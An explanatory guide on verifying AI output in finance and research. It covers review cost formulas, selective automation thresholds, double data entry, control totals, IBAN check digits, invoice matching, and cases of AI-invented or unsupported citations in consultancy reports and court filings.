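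ISA 500 now requires auditors only to consider the reliability of information. The IAASB, the international board behind the standard, is consulting on a revision that would require them to evaluate it. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, reports that the draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliable information. These distinctions are also useful for AI output. For example, an AI's copy of a forged invoice can be accurate and complete even though the invoice is not authentic. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the last quarter of 2027.

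### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when:

error rate × extra share caught × loss per error > cost per item

The extra share caught includes only errors the company would otherwise miss. The cost per item includes the time staff spend on false alarms.

In the invoice example, 50 of the 10,000 invoices have wrong bank details, an error rate of 0.5%. If a clerk alone catches 63% of these errors, adding a comparison with the contract raises this to 90%, and each uncaught error loses the company £2,000, then the comparison is worth 0.005 × 0.27 × £2,000 = £2.70 per invoice.

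Suppose someone has to look up each contract by hand, which takes three minutes and costs £1.50 at £30 an hour. If the comparison also wrongly flags 1% of invoices, perhaps because the supplier has changed banks, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to settle, that adds an average of 5p per invoice. The check then costs £1.55, which is still less than it is worth. But this depends heavily on how good the clerk already is. If the clerk catches 77% of wrong bank details, the rate taken earlier from Beck and colleagues, the comparison adds only 13 percentage points and is worth £1.30, less than it costs. A software comparison that costs a few pence is worth more than it costs in both cases, so the company may gain more from putting its suppliers' account numbers into a database than from hiring a second clerk.

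Wrong cost categories are more common but much less expensive. With an error rate of 0.7%, the same extra share of errors caught and an assumed £20 to correct each one later, a check is worth about 4p per invoice, which is too little to justify spending three minutes on it.

Using an average loss also ignores the difference between large and small invoices. At £1.55 per invoice and 27 extra percentage points, looking up the contract by hand is worth the cost when a wrong payment would lose more than about £1,150, provided that errors are equally common on large and small invoices. *AS 1105* similarly allows auditors to examine every item above a certain amount, or every item of any size if software can do the work effectively. The formula also treats one loss of £200,000 the same as a hundred losses of £2,000, so a small company that might not survive the large loss should spend more on checking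 than the formula suggests.

MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, also recommends focusing on the citations where errors would do the most harm. It suggests looking up the 20% to 30% that the main argument depends on and spot-checking the rest. That seems reasonable for confirming what each source found, which takes time. But checking that a cited work exists usually takes seconds and is worth doing for every citation.

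### Letting some items skip human review

Selective automation means that items which pass stated checks go through without human review, while a person looks at the rest. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sets out when this makes sense. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Let q be the probability that a field is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of review, and r the probability that the field is still wrong after review. The expected costs are:

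accepting the field: (1 − q) × L

reviewing it: c + r × L

Review is better when q < 1 − r − c/L. Suppose a one-minute review costs 50p and misses 37% of errors, so that r = 0.37 × (1 − q). For an account number, where an error loses £2,000, review is worth its cost unless the AI's value is at least 99.96% likely to be correct. For a cost category, where an error loses £20, the threshold is 96%. A single confidence threshold for the whole form would be far too loose for the account number or needlessly strict for the category.

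It is hard to know how likely a value is to be correct. The AI models that Jin and colleagues tested gave signals that were poor guides. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong value, the signals ranked the correct one higher between 54% and 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then built a score from other evidence, including how legible the text was, whether the value appeared where such values usually appear on similar documents, and whether a second model agreed. This score ranked the correct value higher more than 90% of the time. On real invoices, it allowed 49% of the fields to skip review with a target of at most 10% errors among them, and 28% with a target of 5%. With the models' stated confidence, less than 2% of the fields could skip review even at the 10% target.

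Those models initially got only about half of the invoice fields right, so the percentages wouldn't apply to an AI that gets 98% of invoices right. An accounts department also couldn't accept a 5% error rate in account numbers. The experiment supports using outside evidence more strongly than it supports any particular threshold. Arithmetic and format rules added little, but the wrong values in these documents were well formed and none of the documents had identifiers with check digits.

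Confidence scores can work better in a model trained for one kind of document. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a system in which staff review every page but give a full review only to pages with a field below 0.99 confidence. In one task, 19 of the 2,702 pages that passed the threshold were wrong, and 97.2% of all wrong pages went to full review. In another task, which covered owners' details, only 0.6% of pages passed, so the threshold saved almost no reviewing. The lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one set of pages gave 98.7% on another, which is a good reason to test a threshold on documents that weren't used to choose it.

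Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 checked items with no errors. By the same formula, showing the 99.96% accuracy needed for account numbers would take about 7,500. Even that would be too few if invoices that share a supplier's template also share the same errors, as they may. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system that looks for audit risks in US company filings. The system handled 258 of 310 filings automatically and got five of those 258 (1.94%) wrong. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be about 4%. The system also did not pass the separate, stricter statistical test its developers had set for certifying it.

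An average across fields can also hide a serious weakness. An AI that fills in ten fields and always gets the account number wrong but the rest right averages 90% accuracy, so it would score higher than one that is 89% accurate on every field. Lonkar therefore proposes a separate error limit for each critical field. Items with a failed arithmetic check, an unknown currency or no visible evidence for a critical value go to a person or into quarantine, and payments still need their usual authorisation. If no threshold keeps errors within the limits and the workload manageable for reviewers, the company should not automate, nor should it loosen the limits after seeing the test results.

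Selective automation can save a lot of time. *MADP* (2026) describes a working invoice system in which staff spend about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand. At 45 seconds each, the 170 invoices that the sum check flagged in the earlier example would take about two hours a month, while reading all 10,000 for a minute each would take 167 hours.

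But skipping review also lets through the errors the reviewer would have caught. If the company let every invoice with a correct sum skip the clerk, 128 errors would get through each month, compared with 74 when the clerk read everything, because the sum check can't find wrong bank details or cost categories. An invoice should skip review only if it has passed a check on every field where an error would matter. The system in *MADP* raises its confidence to near certainty in fields that pass such checks, which is defensible as long as nobody extends that confidence to the rest of the invoice.

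### Judgements with nothing to compare them with

Some judgements, such as which of a company's risks is the most serious, can't be checked against a record, but a reviewer can first check the facts they depend on. If an AI ranks the loss of a major customer as the top risk, the ranking presumably depends on that customer's share of sales, which is in the accounts.

For the remaining claims, a reviewer can create the missing comparison by reaching their own answer before looking at the AI's. The FRC suggests that an auditor reviewing an AI's list of risks might identify risks independently and compare the two lists, and MIDAS advises researchers to write down their own position before they involve an AI. The order matters, since the Greek teachers who saw a proposed score before giving their own ended up well away from the fair score.

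This means making the judgement twice, so a company will probably want to do it only for decisions with large consequences and a random sample of the others. For cost categories, a budget holder could classify 100 invoices a month without seeing the AI's choices. If the two sets of classifications often differ for the same type of expense, the categories themselves may be unclear. Lonkar recommends recording an ambiguous item as ambiguous instead of forcing a single answer.

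If nobody has the time or knowledge to form a separate view, the company should record the judgement as unverified, name a person responsible for it, and limit what anyone can do based on it. An unverified judgement is acceptable for setting a provisional cost category that the finance team can change at the end of the quarter, but not for cancelling a supplier's contract. A forecast can at least be checked later if someone writes down the prediction and the date on which to compare it with the result.

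## Recomputing figures and re-entering data

Calculations and copied data are the easiest parts of an AI's output to check, because a person or a program can recompute or re-enter the figures. Researchers compared re-entering data with careful reading long before language models existed, when people typed paper forms from clinical trials and surveys into databases.

Barchard and Pace ran the most direct comparison in *Preventing human error* (2011). They randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods, trained them in it and had each enter 30 data sheets. In double entry, a person types everything twice and resolves the differences. In visual checking, the person types everything once and compares the entries with the paper by eye. In single entry, the person types everything once and nobody checks it. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more)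 and was not significantly better than single entry.

Because of the errors, 66% of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a statistic that measures how consistent a test's questions are with one another. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

*A comparison of error detection rates* (2003), a Japanese study by Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, is more useful for estimating a detection rate because it counted the errors that each method found in a working medical database. It used 560 forms from a registry of kidney transplants. Single entry produced 358 errors in 104,720 fields, a rate of 0.34%. Typing the forms a second time (double entry) exposed 88.3% of the errors when a different operator did it, but only 69.0% when the same operator did. Having one person read the entries aloud while another followed on the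 paper form found 59.5% of the errors with a different operator and 39.9% with the same one. Double entry took 74.8 hours in total, 29% more than the 57.9 hours for reading aloud.

### Why the benefit varies so much

Other studies found a much smaller advantage. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) reported an experiment in which visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, but double entry took 45% longer. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results published between 1978 and 2008. It put the error rate at 0.29% of fields for single entry and 0.14% for double entry, a difference of 15 errors per 10,000 fields.

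Part of the explanation is that when one method leaves almost no errors, another can look many times worse, and one or two extra errors can change the ratio greatly. *Quality of Data Entry* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared methods on questionnaires from Danish hip patients. In 21,608 tick-box fields, single entry left eight errors and double entry left one. If double entry had left two, its advantage would have been fourfold instead of eightfold. In 297 fields for handwritten numbers, single entry left two errors and double entry left one, a difference that could easily be chance.

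The pooled figures also mostly compare different projects rather than people whom researchers assigned to different methods. Only eight of the 93 papers that Garza and colleagues found had a comparison group. A team that typed its data once may have had simpler forms or better software than a team that typed everything twice. Differences in how teams count errors can also change the measured error rate by a factor of two or more.

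Error rates also depend on the staff and the forms. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes four sites that used the same double-entry system. The share of fields with errors before correction ranged from 0.02% at the best site to 2.12% at the worst, so a second entry had about a hundred times as many errors per field to find at the worst site. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that error rates in a vaccine trial in the Philippines took six to seven months to settle and differed considerably between types of form.

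In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008) had one person enter the records of 6,446 people in four phases. After each phase, others checked the data and went through the mistakes with that person, whose error rate did not fall. This is evidence against relying on feedback to make a clerk more careful, but the study did not test entering the data twice.

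Mauri and colleagues cite an earlier trial, Reynolds-Haertle and McBride's *Single vs. Double Data Entry in CAST* (1992), as finding no significant reduction in errors from double entry. According to a note on the trial in the bibliography service BibBase, however, errors fell from 0.17% to 0.05% of entries, the work took 37% longer, and the researchers considered the extra time justified. A fall of that size is hard to describe as no benefit, even if the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

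Fewer errors do not always lead to better decisions. In *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues (2020) found that two clerks disagreed on 201 of 28,980 entries (about 0.7%) in four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Correcting the entries hardly changed the results, which were averages over hundreds of children. Errors matter more in an accounts department, where overpaying one supplier doesn't make up for underpaying another.

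### How blind re-entry works

In blind re-entry, a person enters the data again without seeing the first result. After an AI reads an invoice, for example, the software shows a clerk the page and an empty field, and the clerk types the amount. The software converts both values to the same format, so that "1.656,25" and "1,656.25" don't count as a mismatch, and then compares them. If they differ, another person looks at the page and enters the correct amount. The software keeps all three values, so the company can count how often the AI was wrong and how often the clerk was.

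The evidence is against letting the first clerk settle the mismatches. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again the most accurate method. Whenever students using it left an error, they had made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the original sheet, sometimes introducing new errors. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person make the corrections.

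For the same reason, a database without mismatches can still contain errors. The West African project reports a final error rate of 0% at all four sites, after a supervisor confirmed and corrected the differences. But a mistake that both clerks made stays in the database and doesn't count towards the rate.

One of the two entries can come from a machine. In a Brazilian health survey, staff typed the questionnaires into an online system while software read the marked answers from scans. *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* reports that the two versions disagreed on 2.67% of answers in the first comparison, and that the team settled each disagreement by checking the paper questionnaire. A clerk who re-enters data that an AI has read is making much the same check.

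If typing an amount takes ten seconds, re-entering the amounts on 10,000 invoices a month takes about 28 hours, compared with 167 hours for reading each invoice for a minute. At an error rate of 0.3%, close to the pooled rate for single entry, the clerk's own mistakes would also cause about 30 mismatches a month where the AI was right.

A company can limit the work by checking only the fields where an error is expensive, and by putting those fields first on the form. In random checks during the first phase, Mauri and colleagues found errors in 3.64% of the entries they examined near the end of their long form, compared with 0.55% near the beginning.

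Re-entry works best for data that a person can copy without interpreting it. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 6.57% when staff had to search patients' medical records for information, more than twenty times the rate for single entry from a structured form. Choosing a cost category also requires interpretation, so two people who do it separately will often disagree even when neither has made a slip.

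### Adding up the lines

Many financial documents, like invoices, have lines that must add up to a total, so software can check them without anyone typing anything.

Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used this property when extracting data from the budget of the Indian state of Karnataka. The state publishes the budget as seven PDF volumes totalling 1,054 pages. Tables run across many pages, English alternates with the regional language, and no correct digital version existed for comparison. The researchers turned each page into an image and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the tables, giving it the previous page's data so that it could follow tables across pages.

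Software then ran 2,311 checks on the extracted numbers, and 1,952 (84%) passed. In 1,634 of the checks, it added up the most detailed lines and compared the sum with the total one level up, and 80% passed. The other 677 compared totals for the same budget heading from two different tables, and 96% passed. The gap isn't surprising, since one misread figure can make a sum check fail. If the model read each figure correctly 98% of the time, it would get all eleven figures right in a column with ten lines and a total only about 80% of the time.

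The failures were more useful than the pass rate because the software printed the page, row and columns of each mismatch. For example, in the row labelled "Total 09" on page 3 of the first volume, the 2018–19 accounts and the 2020–21 budget matched, but the original and revised budgets for 2019–20 did not. A person checking this failure can examine two columns of one table instead of a 227-page volume. Someone who only needs the 2020–21 budget can ignore the error.

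One misread line makes a check fail even if the other figures it covers are correct, and some of the mistakes may already have been in the published budget, so the 84% does not measure the accuracy of the extraction.

### Control totals and range checks

A control total extends the same idea to a batch of documents. The company calculates a figure from the documents before the AI processes them, then calculates it again from the AI's output. The figure can be a count of the documents, the sum of the amounts, or a hash total, which is a sum with no meaning of its own, such as all the invoice numbers added together.

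Suppose a batch consists of invoice 4471 for €1,656.25, invoice 208 for €420.00 and invoice 9135 for €89.90. The AI skips invoice 208 and enters invoice 9135 twice.

| Control total | From the documents | From the AI's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of invoices | 3 | 3 | Match |
| Sum of amounts | €2,166.15 | €1,836.05 | Mismatch |
| Sum of invoice numbers | 13,814 | 22,741 | Mismatch |

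Checking forms one at a time could not have revealed the missing invoice, because no form existed for it. However, the first set of totals must come from a source other than the AI. The scanner can count documents without extra work, but if a clerk has to type every amount to get the sum, the company has already done the work of re-entry. It might as well compare the amounts one by one, which would also show which invoice is wrong.

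When a document contains no total, software can still test whether a value is plausible. Mauri and colleagues, for example, flagged heights below 140 cm or above 195 cm and then checked the paper records. Such filters found errors in people's ages more efficiently than random checks. Of the 416 ages the software flagged, 11 were wrong, compared with one of 800 drawn at random. The filter also did better than random checks for the number of children, but for age at marriage the difference wasn't statistically significant.

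Range checks raise many false alarms, though. Only 38 of the 827 heights the software flagged were wrong. Range checks also miss any mistake that produces a value within the allowed range. A limit of €10,000 would flag an invoice if the AI misread €1,656.25 as €165,625, but not if it misread the amount as €1,565.25.

### Check digits

Designers of account numbers built in a calculation for checking them, because the digits have no total to recompute. An IBAN has two check digits after the country code, which software can use to test the whole number.

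To check the sample Belgian IBAN BE68 5390 0754 7034, the software moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, starting with 10 for A, so B becomes 11 and E becomes 14. The result, 539007547034111468, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, as every valid IBAN does.

If the AI misreads the 3 near the end as an 8, it enters BE68 5390 0754 7084. The same steps then give 539007547084111468, which leaves a remainder of 90, so the software rejects the number.

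The test catches every misreading of a single digit, because the error changes the long number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten, and 97, a prime number, never divides that difference evenly. It also catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits, which changes the number by 9 times the difference between the digits, times a power of ten. 97 never divides that evenly either. If the AI gets several digits wrong at random, the result still passes about once in 97 times.

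Of the 50 wrong bank details in the invoice example, this check would catch nearly all the misread numbers, but none of the cases in which the AI copied a different, valid IBAN from the page.

### Having the model write a formula

Some checks require more than adding up a column. A lender may need to confirm that a payslip is consistent with a tax form, and the relevant figures appear in different places on each applicant's documents. A language model can find the figures and work out which calculations to do, but may then get the arithmetic wrong.

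*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Canadian bank BMO that divides the work between AI models and ordinary software. Suppose the rule is that gross pay minus deductions must equal net pay. One model writes a formula with the figures from the payslip, such as 4,200 − 830 − 215, and the software calculates the result, 3,155. A second model compares the formula with the rule. If they don't match, the first model can rewrite the formula up to twice, using the rejected one as an example of what to avoid.

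The researchers tested the system on about 1,000 scanned documents from Canadian mortgage applications, for which experts had worked out the right answers. They then removed the formula step and let the model do the calculations itself. The share of responses that didn't exactly match the experts' answers rose from 7% to 56% on arithmetic checks with additional conditions, and from 5% to 10% on arithmetic checks without them. It hardly changed for rules that required no arithmetic.

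Shu and colleagues removed the software calculation and the second model's review together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, so the gap is probably smaller now. But the complete system cost less than a cent more per rule than simpler versions, and an auditor can also read a written formula months later and run it again.

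### Recomputing published statistics

Statcheck, a program for checking statistics in research papers, relies on a similar redundancy. Psychology papers usually report a statistical test with three numbers: the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Because the first two determine the third, the program can find these results in the text, recalculate each p-value and flag any reported value that doesn't match.

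For example, a paper might report a t statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .04. The correct two-sided p-value is about .07. Since researchers conventionally treat p-values below .05 as statistically significant, the mistake makes a nonsignificant result appear significant.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. About half of the papers that reported significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight contained one that may have changed a conclusion about significance. All of these papers had been through peer review, but evidently few reviewers recomputed the p-values, though they could have done so from the numbers on the page.

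Some journals now run the program statcheck on manuscripts before publication. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies*, examined more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that had adopted it and two similar journals that had not. Reporting inconsistencies, including those that affected whether a result was significant, fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

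The journals chose whether to adopt the program, so other reforms may account for some of the decline. A consistent set of numbers can also be wrong, because the test statistic and the p-value will agree even if the researcher analysed a data file with typing errors.

### What recomputation misses

If recomputing the totals in the invoice example catches 72 of the 80 wrong amounts, or 90%, it misses eight, while an attentive clerk would miss 14 at the rate assumed earlier. The assumed 90% is close to the 88.3% that Kawado and colleagues measured for re-entry by a different operator, though they studied typing errors, not sums.

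In one of the eight, for example, the supplier from the OpenPeppol sample might have already received a €500 deposit, which the invoice deducts on its second page. The AI reads the first page correctly but misses the deduction and enters the total as the amount to pay.

| | On the invoice | On the AI's form |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days at €400 | €2,800.00 | €2,800.00 |
| Credit, three days at €500 | −€1,500.00 | −€1,500.00 |
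| Insurance | €25.00 | €25.00 |
| VAT at 25% | €331.25 | €331.25 |
| Total | €1,656.25 | €1,656.25 |
| Deposit already paid | −€500.00 | missing |
| Amount to pay | €1,156.25 | €1,656.25 |

The software adds up the lines, gets €1,656.25 and records a match, and the company pays €500 too much. A clerk who re-entered the amount to pay from the document would probably find the error, because they would have to look for that figure on the page. The company could also have the software subtract any deposits in its own payment records.

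Wrong inputs cause a related problem. In one version of the experiment by Shu and colleagues, the model kept the formula step but worked only from images of the pages, without the text and layout that the system normally extracts first. It failed on 66% of the arithmetic checks with additional conditions, even though software still did the calculations.

Recomputing a figure won't reveal a wrong formula if the check uses the same formula. In the earlier example of a company whose revenue rose from £7.2 million to £8.2 million, the growth rate is 14%. An AI that divides the increase by the later figure gets 12%, and so does a spreadsheet that uses the AI's formula. The person who sets up the check should therefore start from the definition of growth rather than from the AI's working.

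Errors can also cancel out. Two mistakes of exactly €90 in opposite directions are unlikely to occur by chance, but an AI reading a table can easily swap the amounts in two rows. In the Karnataka budget, a swap between two lines under the same heading would leave the total unchanged. In a batch of invoices, two suppliers would receive each other's payments, while the count, the sum of the amounts and the sum of the invoice numbers would all still match. Comparing the amount on each invoice separately would expose both errors.

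Check digits also can't show whether a valid number is the right one. WJEC's *How input data is checked for errors*, a teaching sheet from the British exam board, gives the similar example of a postcode that has the correct format but is wrong for the address. An invoice may show the IBAN of the supplier's former bank in small print at the bottom, or the buyer's own IBAN beside the terms for direct debit. If the AI copies either of these, the number still passes the check with a remainder of 1, and a clerk who re-enters it may choose the same wrong line. Only a record of which account belongs to the supplier can show which IBAN is correct.

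## Confirming facts and citations against a second source

A second source must not derive from the AI's output, the document the AI read, or a page that copied either. For example, a supplier record can expose a wrong IBAN on an invoice only if nobody copied the number into the record from that invoice. Asking a chatbot where it found a fact, opening another copy of the invoice, or finding a news story that repeats the press release the AI read does not add an independent source.

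It can be hard to recognise that a second source has copied the first. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on AI and customer experience, which gave 55% as the share of chief executives who rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives that month gave 71%, according to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations. The questions may have differed, since the 71% called AI "a top investment priority" and not necessarily the top one. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated claims from *Total Experience*, including the 55%, and chatbots cited the report too. Anyone checking the 55% could have found several pages that agreed, all of which got the number from KPMG.

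### Matching an invoice with the order and the delivery

Most companies already have second sources for invoices. In a three-way match, software compares the invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price, and with the goods receipt, which records what arrived. Suppose a company orders 40 chairs at €90 each and its warehouse counts 38 on delivery.

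| | Purchase order | Goods receipt | AI's reading of the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Price each | €90 | – | €90 |
| Total | €3,600 | – | €3,600 |

The invoice adds up and the AI read it correctly, so recomputing or re-entering the total would give a match. The goods receipt shows that two chairs are missing, so the company can dispute €180 of the bill. A three-way match would also catch an AI that mistook a payment reminder for a new invoice, because the software would find that the supplier had already billed for all 40 chairs.

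The match works because a buyer, a warehouse worker and the supplier create the three records separately. If the warehouse worker copies "40" from the supplier's delivery note without counting, the receipt only repeats the supplier's figure. If the company lets the AI fill in missing receipts from the invoices, those quantities will always match, so comparing them won't catch any errors.

Services are harder to match than goods because there is no delivery to count, so someone who used the service has to confirm it was provided. Many companies also allow a small difference in price to avoid constant false alarms, so any error within that tolerance passes.

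### Matching bank details with the supplier record

Purchase orders rarely include a bank account, so the company needs another record to catch the 50 invoices a month with wrong bank details. The software can use the order number to find the supplier's record and compare the account there with the one on the AI's form. If this catches 90% of the errors, five would remain, compared with 12 for the attentive clerk at the rate assumed earlier.

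The comparison misses those five because the supplier record contains the same wrong number. For example, the AI may copy the IBAN of a supplier's former bank from the small print, and this matches the record if nobody has updated it. Or an employee may have created the record from an earlier form on which the AI had made the same mistake.

Fraud can corrupt the record too. Someone posing as the supplier persuades an employee to enter a new bank account. Forged invoices with that account will then match the record. The real supplier's next invoice won't match, and a clerk who trusts the record may replace the correct account with the fraudster's. A corrupted record affects every invoice from that supplier, so all five uncaught errors could come from a single bad entry. Checking the invoices more carefully wouldn't help.

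The company therefore has to protect the record with a separate process. Neither the AI nor the clerks who approve invoices should be able to change the record. When someone requests a change, an employee calls the supplier on a number from the original contract, not the one in the request, and a second employee approves the change. The system keeps the old and new account numbers, the date and the name of the person who confirmed the change. The bank can also check that the payee's name matches the account.

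The process also has to handle false alarms. If the comparison wrongly flags 1% of invoices, as assumed earlier, the clerk will see about 100 false alarms a month alongside the 45 real errors. A clerk who has learned that most mismatches are harmless may start accepting the number on the invoice, even when the invoice is forged.

### Checking that a cited work exists

Checking a citation means first confirming that the work exists, then looking in it for a passage that supports the claim.

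The first check on a cited web page can be simply opening the link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used software to do this for 53,090 links from ten AI models and research agents. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of the links failed. The software then looked for the dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found no trace of between 3% and 13% of all the links. These had probably never existed, but the archive is incomplete, so some may have led to real pages that nobody saved.

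Rao and colleagues then gave the checking software to three models and let them correct their own links. The share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%. The software could not classify up to a fifth of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers tested a sample of these in a real browser, most were live or merely blocked. A smaller model ran the check but kept proposing links that the software had already flagged, so the check helps only if someone or something acts on its result.

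For books and articles, software can look up the title, authors and identifier in a catalogue. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a test of one such program on 100 citations that an expert had found to be fabricated. The program missed six, all of which combined several kinds of falsification. Every citation in the test was false, so the result doesn't show how often the program would flag a genuine one. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) warns that real works missing from the databases can cause false alarms. GPTZero says its own checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms, because it flags anything it can't verify online. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a citation was invented, but it does give a person reason to look further.

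Attentive reading is a poor substitute for these searches. Fortune (2026) reported that papers with invented citations had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In a patent case before the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026), a lawyer received his colleagues' drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. No quotation or citation stood out to him, so he did not check any, and the filings went to court with defective AI-generated citations.

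### Checking that the work supports the claim

GPTZero first judged whether each of the 45 citations in KPMG's report pointed to a real work. Where it could identify a likely source, it then judged whether that source supported KPMG's claim. The table below combines the two sets of verdicts.

| Does the work exist as cited? | Citations | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
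|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure, usually because the title is wrong | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No, several details are wrong or invented | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to tell | 12 | – | – | – |

Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the claim. Of the 28 inaccurate citations for which GPTZero found a likely source, 11 led to one that did. The numbers are small, but they show why checking that a citation is accurate and checking that its source supports the claim are both necessary.

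Several of the unsupported claims had sources on roughly the right subject. KPMG cited a Microsoft article about the telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the article were people. It also cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway for claims about AI agents that recommend journeys and predict disruptions, although the release contains no reference to AI.

GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has a commercial interest in finding bad citations. It also had to guess which sources KPMG meant, and KPMG may have intended some footnotes to cover only part of a passage. Still, KPMG withdrew the report, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

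A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covered four reports published between 2024 and 2026 by PwC Middle East, part of another large accounting network. Only four of their citations met GPTZero's definition of an invented citation, so checking that each source existed would have missed most of the problems. One report claimed that Danish public institutions use data from "Citizen Pulse", a PwC framework for analysing citizen feedback, but cited the home page of Denmark's public service portal, where the framework doesn't appear. PwC made similar claims about Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia. GPTZero found no evidence for any of them, although PwC Australia had run surveys under the same name. Another report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, but the cited source gives the number as 3.58 million.

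International Accounting Bulletin reported that the Financial Times had verified GPTZero's findings about PwC. PwC told the newspaper that it has quality control processes "we expect all our people to adhere to", as quoted in TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. According to The Decoder, PwC Middle East also said it was updating a limited number of citations. A new citation solves the problem only if the claim is true, so if no government uses Citizen Pulse, PwC has to remove the claim that one does.

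### Leiske v. Kidd

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a Delaware lawyer tried to correct false citations without correcting the claims they were meant to support. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented citations, quotations and legal principles. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version.

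In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, found that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* (2002) for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have financial interests aligned with it. That decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. The lawyer nevertheless insisted that the cited cases were real and supported his arguments.

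Deleting the quotation marks also made the errors harder to find. A program can check whether a quotation appears in a decision, but a paraphrase has to be compared with the decision's reasoning. In an earlier case before the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a brief attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real decision about a request for an arrest warrant. The judge did not find the sentence in that decision or in any other case. A text search could not have exposed the error if the writer had paraphrased the sentence.

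In November the court ordered the lawyer in *Leiske* to pay $2,500. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led internal AI training. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking them. The firm avoided a penalty because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training, but neither safeguard kept the false principles out of the brief. Requiring a page number and a supporting passage for every cited principle would probably have worked better, because nobody could have supplied such a passage for *Perconti*.

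### How often real citations fail to support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PwC's US firm measured the problem on a larger scale. They had 14 AI models write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. Software then fetched each cited page, and an AI judge compared it with the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. At those rates, a report with 40 citations would contain between 9 and 24 that did not support what the AI had written.

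When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 two tool calls, such as searches, its sources supported 79% of its claims. When they allowed 150, the share fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. A long list of references therefore doesn't show that an AI got its facts right.

The study may overstate the problem. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have applied to only some of them, and it counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Newer models may also do better. Even so, the gap between working links and supported claims is too large to rely on checking only that a source exists.

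### How accurate automated support checks are

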